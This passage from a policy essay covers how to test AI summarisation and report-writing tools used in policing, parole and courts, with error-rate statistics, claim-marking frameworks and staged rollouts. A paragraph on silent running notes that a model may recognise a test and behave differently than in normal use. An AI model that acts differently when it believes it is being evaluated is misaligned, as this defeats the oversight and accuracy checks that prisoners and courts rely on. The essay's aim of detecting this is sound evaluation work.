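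The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the government doesn't appear to have published the promised summary of responses. The call proposed covering software-generated evidence, including AI output, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as video footage. An AI transcript is hard to classify because the device records the speech but the software generates the words.

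In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption. Under their amendment, computer evidence would be admissible only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

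Reversing the burden would not by itself solve the hallucination problem. A language model that invents a detail in a witness statement, such as clear weather, may be working as its developer intended, so it could pass a test of whether the computer was "operating properly". A better test would be how often the software's output is wrong. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated for AI, including AI-written statements and crime reports.

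### Risks that the rules leave untested

Calder and colleagues group their 17 risks to the progress of a case into four categories. The table compares these categories with the strictest requirements above, which are the EU's high-risk duties and the draft of Rule 707. It makes the generous assumption that these requirements applied to every tool.

| Category | Risks | What could still go untested |
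|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Completeness; accuracy; out-of-date data; linguistic style; cultural misinterpretation; bias; intermediate drafts | Omissions, changes in style and dialect, and discarded drafts |
| Inputs | Prompt design; prompt attacks; leaks | How results vary with the user's prompts |
| Evaluation | No ground truth; no agreed tests or benchmarks | Whether the accuracy test is valid |
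| Engineering | Reliability; version and settings; supplier; chained tools; expert witnesses | Errors that build up across several tools |

Accuracy checks can miss omissions because the rules don't specify which errors count. For example, a safety filter might remove a swear word from a transcript. Calder and colleagues point out that the exact words can matter when proving an offence or establishing what an officer said during an arrest. AI could also make two officers' statements almost identical, which a defence lawyer might present as collusion even if every sentence were true.

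The evaluation risks make the other tests less reliable. There is often no single correct answer to compare a summary with, and Calder and colleagues found no consensus on how to test AI tools for policing. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that many didn't validly measure what they were supposed to. A developer could therefore meet a duty to report accuracy by using a poor test.

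The most obvious gap is that no instrument in the first table clearly requires anyone to test a whole sequence of AI tools used together. A police force might translate an interview with one tool, draft the statement with another and write the case summary with a third. Each tool could pass its own test while errors accumulated across the sequence. If the defence later challenged the result, it might find that the version of a tool that the police had used no longer existed or that the supplier had closed. The defence would also need an expert, and Calder and colleagues warn that suitable experts may not be available.

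A rule that requires testing before deployment does little if an organisation doesn't know that its staff are using AI. In 2025, the authorities in Birmingham banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly on the basis of police intelligence that mentioned an earlier game against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later told MPs that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, and that the force had previously believed it came from a Google search.

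### The case for light rules

Strict rules could slow cases. The Ministry of Justice warned that making prosecutors prove that every computer works correctly could delay trials, including those for rape and fraud, which often depend on digital evidence. Testing also costs money, and small police forces and public defenders' offices have little to spare. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents M-25-21 as a way to adopt AI faster, with chief AI officers acting as "change agents and AI advocates" instead of overseeing bureaucracy.

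Rules written too early may also become outdated. NACDL wants more protection for defendants but urged the committee to pause, because states often copy the federal rules and could be left with old definitions.

Existing duties cover many AI errors. Lawyers are responsible for the briefs they sign and officers for the reports they write, and caseworkers must read the evidence. People who can be punished for a false statement have a reason to check it, whatever software produced it.

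These duties are weak because they lead to consequences only after someone finds the error. Nevada County's prosecutors might never have corrected their briefs in Taylor McGrath's case if the defence had not looked up the citations. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system that made it.

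Fears of delay may also be exaggerated. James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the Post Office's victims, told the Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". He gave no figures, and courts in those countries work differently. But the ministry's warning concerns proof in every prosecution, whereas pre-release testing would be done only once for each version of a tool. A single evaluation of Justice Transcribe could have informed its use in more than a million meetings.

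## How to test a system before someone's liberty depends on it

The law rarely requires anyone to measure errors, so most of the testing is up to the public bodies that buy AI tools and the companies that sell them. The Parole Board for England and Wales, for example, plans to make "carefully governed use of AI" between 2026 and 2028 to reduce low-risk administrative work and improve access to information. A tool that summarises prisoners' files could fit that description, but a mistake in a summary could keep someone in prison.

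AI errors have already affected a parole decision in Australia. Sue Neill-Fraser, convicted of killing her partner, was on parole in Tasmania under a ban on speaking to the media. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that a document the parole board used contained invented case law, and that the discovery helped overturn the ban. Carolino (2026) reports in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* that the review will cover unreliable AI-generated material in the board's cases. A test before use would look for such errors.

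### Choosing the use and the cases

Suppose that Daniel Reed is back in prison for allegedly breaking the conditions of his release, and a parole panel has to decide whether to let him out again. His file contains 300 pages of police reports, probation notes, risk assessments and prison records. A hypothetical tool condenses it to three pages.

The testers first write down which documents will be summarized, the model's version and settings, the prompt, who will read the summary, and what else those people will read. An omission from the summary may do little harm if panel members also read the whole file, but it could decide the case if they read only the summary. A good result for the first use therefore doesn't justify the second. Before seeing any results, the testers should also decide what counts as an error and what error rate would stop the launch.

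The testers then collect closed cases, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. A random sample shows how the tool performs on a typical caseload, but it will include few hard files, so they need a second sample of cases involving notes from poor recordings, interviews through interpreters, or rare offences.

The two samples need separate results. Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 6 of 600 ordinary files (1%) and 20 of 200 hard ones (10%). Pooling them gives 3.3%, which describes neither group. If hard files make up 5% of the real caseload, the overall rate is:

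0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

A prisoner with a hard file still faces a 10% risk. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project that used three kinds of generative AI to produce police reports. Error rates for these real tools also varied, both between products and between types of report.

### Marking each claim against the file

Two experts who work for neither the vendor nor the buyer, such as a former panel member and a defence lawyer, should mark each summary. Before seeing the summary, each expert reads the file and lists the facts a panel would need, so they can check for omissions later. They then divide the summary into claims and check each one that matters.

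*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives a framework that helps define which claims in a legal answer matter and what it takes to support them. It calls a claim consequential if changing whether it is true would plausibly change what someone does, or their view of a risk, right or deadline. In a parole summary, a claim would be consequential if such a change could affect release or its conditions.

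The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong even though the citation is real and on the right subject. The same answer would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

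Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore judge a claim together with its source and context, and call the claim warranted only if it meets five conditions. They designed the conditions for legal claims and think document summaries may need a lighter version, but all five can apply to the facts in Reed's file.

| Condition | How a summary of Reed's file could fail it |
|---|---|
| The source exists | It cites a psychologist's report that nobody wrote |
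| The source supports the claim | It cites a probation note for a threat that the note doesn't mention |
| The source applies to this case | It uses a note about Reed's cousin Mark |
| The source is current | It gives Reed's 2024 risk rating, which a 2026 assessment replaced |
| The source has the status claimed for it | It presents a neighbour's allegation as a proven offence |

The markers can also record partial support, as when the file shows one missed alcohol test but the summary mentions "missed tests". A true-or-false mark would hide that kind of exaggeration.

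The framework also grades how a system responds when its sources are inadequate, for example by narrowing its answer, asking for a missing fact, warning the user, correcting a false premise or abstaining. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a response zero on this part if it presents an unsupported claim about detention, immigration or a deadline as settled law, however good the rest is. The summary would score zero if it stated without support that the law barred Reed's release before 2028. The framework also caps a system's credit for refusing when it could have given a useful, narrower answer, so a system can't get full marks by refusing everything.

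The framework has had only a small trial. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each by hand. None of the six straightforward answers named an invented source, but five failed the full test. All six blanket refusals failed on response. The trial shows that markers can separate the categories, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail, because the researchers wrote the answers to show these differences. They accept that the framework is less urgent if it rarely changes the result of an evaluation.

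They also propose weighting errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error rate = total weight of unsupported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

Suppose Reed's summary has 18 background claims with a weight of 1 and two claims about his risk with a weight of 10. If one of the risk claims is wrong, the ordinary error rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, but the weighted rate is 10/38, or 26%. Because the result depends heavily on the weights, Taranukhin and Shwartz want designers to set them in advance and show how other weights would change the result. Omissions still need a separate figure, the share of the experts' listed facts that the summary left out.

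The experts' answers need checking too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of tasks that are easy for people, shows that even simple questions can have faulty answer keys. After people had tried the questions, an audit removed 115 of the 251 remaining groups of questions for faults such as ambiguity and wrong reference answers. Similarly, Ovcharov's database of Ukrainian statutes was incomplete, which made genuine citations look false. Two experts should therefore mark each parole summary separately, and a third should settle disagreements. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend publishing the level of agreement for each type of judgement, because people will probably agree more often that a source exists than that it supports an inference.

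AI markers would be cheaper, but they can make the same mistakes as the tool they are checking. Software can direct experts to suspicious passages, although many of its warnings will be false alarms. An expert should still confirm every judgement that could affect liberty.

### Grading errors by severity

Recidiviz, an American software nonprofit, grades its AI meeting notes on a simpler three-point scale. A note is BAD if it could lead to the wrong official response, for example by recording that someone uses drugs when they said they don't. A PARTIAL note has significant errors that cause inconvenience or reduce trust, such as assigning a task to the wrong person. A GOOD note has only the small distortions that a human note-taker might introduce.

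The provider defines these grades, and its own trained reviewers apply them. Recidiviz requires the BAD and PARTIAL rates to stay below limits that get stricter at each stage of a release. Its description includes neither the limits nor the measured rates, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the system is.

Grading errors by severity is more useful than claiming that a product is "98% error free", which Recidiviz criticises because it doesn't show the effect of the remaining 2%. But the harm from an error may depend on how someone later uses the document. Recidiviz lists a wrong timestamp as a PARTIAL error, for example, though the wrong time could make it look as if Reed broke a curfew.

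According to the Federation of American Scientists, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, described a similar problem in an otherwise excellent AI-assisted police report, which mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The mistake might not affect the facts of the case, but a defence lawyer could use it to discredit an officer who had sworn that the report was accurate. For the parole tool, markers should therefore consider later uses as well as the next decision, and choose the more serious grade when in doubt. They should also grade an omission as BAD if it could change the decision.

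### How many clean cases are enough

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt, and the size of the doubt depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of BAD summaries is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

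(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If testers find no BAD summaries in 100 files, they can therefore conclude only that the BAD rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 files with no BAD summaries. If they find one BAD summary, they need about 4,750 files, and if they find two, about 6,300.

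A good tool can fail this test by bad luck. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 summaries without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors is therefore better than a smaller one that allows none.

The rule also shows why an overall result can't reassure every group. None of the 3,000 summaries in the table has a BAD error. The group sizes are invented.

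| Group | Files | BAD rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| All prisoners | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Women | 150 | 2% |
| Prisoners who needed an interpreter | 90 | 3.3% |
| Prisoners with a rare offence | 30 | 10% |

If the true BAD rate for files involving interpreters were 2%, 20 times the target, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing no BAD summaries in 90 files. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of five groups, testers would need about 15,000 files in total. There may not be enough files for rare offences. The panel could then use the tool only for groups with enough evidence, and have someone read the other files in full.

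The cases also have to be independent. Ten summaries of each of 300 files don't count as 3,000 cases, because a confusing file may cause the same error ten times. Files that repeat the same officer's notes also provide less information than unrelated files.

A cautious launch can take a long time to produce enough evidence. Recidiviz limits how many meetings its tool can record in the early phases. The last column shows how long each phase would take to reach 3,000 human-reviewed notes, although Recidiviz doesn't present 1 in 1,000 as its target.

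| Phase | Users | Meetings per week, at most | Share that people review | Weeks to 3,000 reviewed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | 100% | 150 |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 | 100% | 60 |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 | 10%, including all flagged notes | 150 |
| 4 | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample, size not given | Unknown |

An automated checker reviews the other notes in phase 3, but the reliability of its results depends on its recall, the share of errors it catches. These phases are a sensible way to limit harm and find common problems, but they would be slow to prove that serious errors are rare, which is another reason to test on closed cases first.

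### Repeating the test and rewording the input

Because a model's output can vary between runs, testers should repeat and reword the test. To measure how much this variation matters, Kelly and colleagues ran 544 prompts six times each on 18 models. The prompts were arranged in 136 families of four closely related questions. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers.

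The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on the stricter measure they succeeded with only 85.8% of the families on average. Gaps between models could also be much larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts where its answers varied. Repeating a prompt would reveal only the second kind. Rewording it helps reveal the first, because a model that failed one question in a family of four often answered the other three correctly every time.

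These scores don't predict how often a model would misstate a parole file. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only questions, the top nine models still ranged from 83% to 97% on the stricter measure.

The testers could therefore run the tool five times on each of a few hundred files and record the worst summary as well as the average. They could also shuffle the documents, reword the user's instructions or change Reed's name to one more common in another ethnic group. None of these changes should alter the important facts in the summary. The testers should also make small changes that do matter, such as replacing "denied drinking" with "admitted drinking", and check that the summary reflects them.

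Outsiders can do some of this testing too. Illingworth reconstructed the unpublished prompt for the Home Office's asylum summaries, sat an interview himself and ran the prompt 100 times to show how the results varied. A reconstruction can't establish the real tool's error rate, but the Home Office could easily run the same test on its own system.

### Comparing the tool with people

For a human baseline, staff should summarise the same files without AI, in the time they would normally have, and the experts should mark all the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. Giving staff extra time would make the tool look worse than it is, and comparing it with a perfect summary would hold it to a standard that nobody meets now.

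Kelly and colleagues' method is a good one to follow. For each question, four people who had not worked on it answered without AI, web search or a calculator, and a reviewer separated their mistakes from faults in the question. On the final set of original questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models were on a single try.

People also did worst on mathematical and verbal reasoning and best on images, while the models did the opposite. People and models with the same error rate can therefore make very different mistakes, so a panel used to spotting an officer's errors may not notice the tool's.

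A fair comparison needs a large sample if errors are rare. If people make serious errors in 2% of summaries and the tool in 1%, each group needs about 2,300 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 10% and 5%, about 430 per group are enough.

### Measuring the decision

Accuracy matters because people base decisions on the text, but few evaluations measure those decisions. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) mapped 45 AI tools in UK civil, family and administrative justice. Only a small minority had a public evaluation, and many of the evaluations relied on users' own estimates of time saved. She found no UK study of how AI assistance affected the people whose cases it was used in, and no evaluation of a deployed UK tool that tested whether human oversight worked. Her review didn't cover criminal justice,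 but she sees the same conditions there.

Carnegie Mellon researchers tested oversight by asking experienced police officers to correct reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and were working in a university exercise, so they might do better on the job. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the study doesn't give the number of officers or the share of errors they missed.

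A trial of the parole tool could randomly divide panel members into three groups and give them the same closed cases. One group would get only the file, another the file and an accurate summary, and the third the file and a summary with a serious error. The third group is essential because it would show the effect of a faulty summary, which the Home Office's screened asylum pilot could not. The planted errors should be modelled on mistakes the tool has made. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that the errors Axon plants in draft police reports don't resemble the ones AI makes.

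The groups can be compared even if there is no single right decision on Reed's release. Suppose panels release him in 45% of trials with an accurate summary and 30% with one that falsely records drinking. The error then changes about 15 decisions in 100, even though everyone had the full file. If the tool wrote 10,000 summaries and 1 in 1,000 had an error like that, those errors would change one or two decisions.

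### Silent running, updates and public results

Once the tool has been tested on closed cases, it should run silently on live ones. It summarises each new file, but the panel decides without seeing the summary, and experts mark a sample of the summaries afterwards. This tests the tool on current files, with their missing pages and bad scans, while nobody relies on it. The testers need a rule that if the tool finds an important fact the staff missed, they will check it against the file and tell the panel, even though this slightly spoils the comparison.

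Silent running also helps with models that recognise a test. A model may recognise one from artificial names or unusually tidy documents, and then behave differently than in normal use. A silent run uses the same files and prompts as real work. A much higher error rate in the silent run than in the earlier test would suggest that the test was too easy or that the model had recognised it.

The model behind a tool can also change after a test. Before Kelly and colleagues began their main evaluation, requests for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had started going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave out the older model. A buyer could miss the same kind of change. Settings also affect results. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% on the strict measure with low reasoning effort and 80.5% with high.

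The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes to the model, prompt or settings. After each change, the testers can run the old and new versions on the same files and mark the differences. They should add new files each time so that the vendor can't tune the tool to a familiar test. They should also keep exact copies of the old files. Ovcharov couldn't repeat his first evaluation because routine maintenance had overwritten the database within ten weeks. Recidiviz continues human checks after launch and returns a tool to an earlier phase if errors rise for long enough.

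Finally, the results should be public. A useful report would give the tool's version, the number of files and how the testers chose them, the errors of each grade, the results for each group and the human baseline. It would also list serious errors found after launch. Illingworth reports that the Home Office has not published the prompt, marking form or equality assessments for its asylum tool, or an evaluation of the tool's rollout.

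A single accuracy figure can be true and still mislead if nobody explains how it was calculated. Michigan was due to begin testing a new system for classifying prisoners, with technology from Recidiviz, on 1 December 2026. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate but don't explain the calculation. If the old system was right 60% of the time, "30% more accurate" could mean that the new one is right 78% of the time, or that it makes 30% fewer errors and is right 72% of the time. This system makes predictions instead of writing text, but an accuracy claim for an AI summariser would need the same explanation.

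### A federal testing programme

Most police departments could not run a test like this alone. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, to do it for them, in consultation with NIST, the government's standards agency. Researchers would first develop a way to measure the accuracy and completeness of AI-generated police reports. Government staff would then test every new product and major update and send the results to the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies. The proposal is based on NIST's existing programme for testing face recognition.

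The economic case for a shared public test is strong. If experts spent an hour on each of 3,000 reports, the test would take 3,000 hours, or ten minutes for each of 18,000 agencies. No single agency has much reason to pay for research that benefits thousands of others. A public programme could also compare products on the same recordings, which vendors' own studies don't do.

The proposal includes no federal mandates, so an agency could still buy a product that had done badly in testing. A vendor might also refuse access, as Thomson Reuters first did with its main legal research tool. Congress could deal with both problems by tying police grants to the use of tested products, although this would in effect be a mandate. Defence lawyers might distrust tests run by the department that prosecutes federal crimes, so the programme would need outside reviewers and published methods.

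Federal test results can't replace local checks, because a product might do well on average but badly with a particular region's accents or a department's old cameras. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that each agency start with lower-risk reports, such as traffic incidents, and expand only after checking the results. The federal test could rule out poor products, and local checks could show how officers use the rest.

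### Cost, delay and the acceptable error rate

Testing on this scale takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first set of 250 legal questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours, or up to an hour per question. Parole files are much longer. If two experts each spent three hours on each of 3,000 files, the work would take 18,000 hours, or about a year for 11 people. That is a lot for one parole board, but only 4% of the 450,000 hours a year that the Ministry of Justice expects Justice Transcribe to save.

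Poor tools would cost far less to test because they fail early, and only a tool that keeps doing well needs the full test. If 5% of a tool's summaries are BAD, the first 100 files have a 99.4% chance of exposing at least one.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, because slow hearings also keep people in prison. If the tool brought each of 1,000 hearings forward by a week, and panels released a quarter of the prisoners, it would save 250 weeks in prison. But suppose 15% of BAD summaries change the decision, and half of those changes wrongly keep someone in prison for another year.

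| BAD rate | Decisions changed per 1,000 hearings | Extra weeks in prison | Weeks saved by earlier hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 78 | 250 |
| 10% | 15 | 390 | 250 |

At the lower rate, prisoners would lose more time waiting for a full test than they would through the tool's mistakes, but at the higher rate the wait would protect them. The other half of the changed decisions would wrongly release someone, which could endanger victims. The time saving is also uncertain, since some AI tools have saved none. A quick test of a few hundred files would be enough to show which rate applies, so the danger of delay justifies testing in stages rather than skipping the test.

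Delay may not keep AI out of the files. Recidiviz reports that many probation and parole officers already use general-purpose AI tools for notes and plans. While a board tests an approved tool, it also needs to stop staff from using untested ones.

Refusing to set an acceptable error rate would leave the existing rate in place, whatever it is. Some people may still object to setting one when a mistake can take away someone's freedom. Recidiviz takes a similar position in principle, holding that overall improvement doesn't justify a worse outcome for any individual. No tool could meet that standard if people applied it literally, and neither could the staff who write summaries now. Nor could any test prove that the error rate is zero, because 3/*n* never reaches zero.

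As a workable minimum, the tool should make no more BAD errors than people do, overall or in any group large enough to measure. One reason to demand more is that a fault in the tool could affect every prisoner in the country, while an officer's bad habit affects only that officer's files. A higher rate might be tolerable if prisoners could read their summaries and correct them before the hearing, although that would be less help to someone who can't read well or doesn't speak English.

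The error limit is a judgement about harm, so statisticians can't set it alone. Confidence-threshold scoring requires the same kind of judgement, because somebody has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Vendors want to sell the tool and the agencies that buy it want to save time, so neither should have the final decision. For parole in England and Wales, ministers could consult prisoners, victims and defence lawyers, then propose separate limits for errors that make a prisoner look more dangerous and errors that hide a danger. Parliament could approve these limits before anyone sees the test results.
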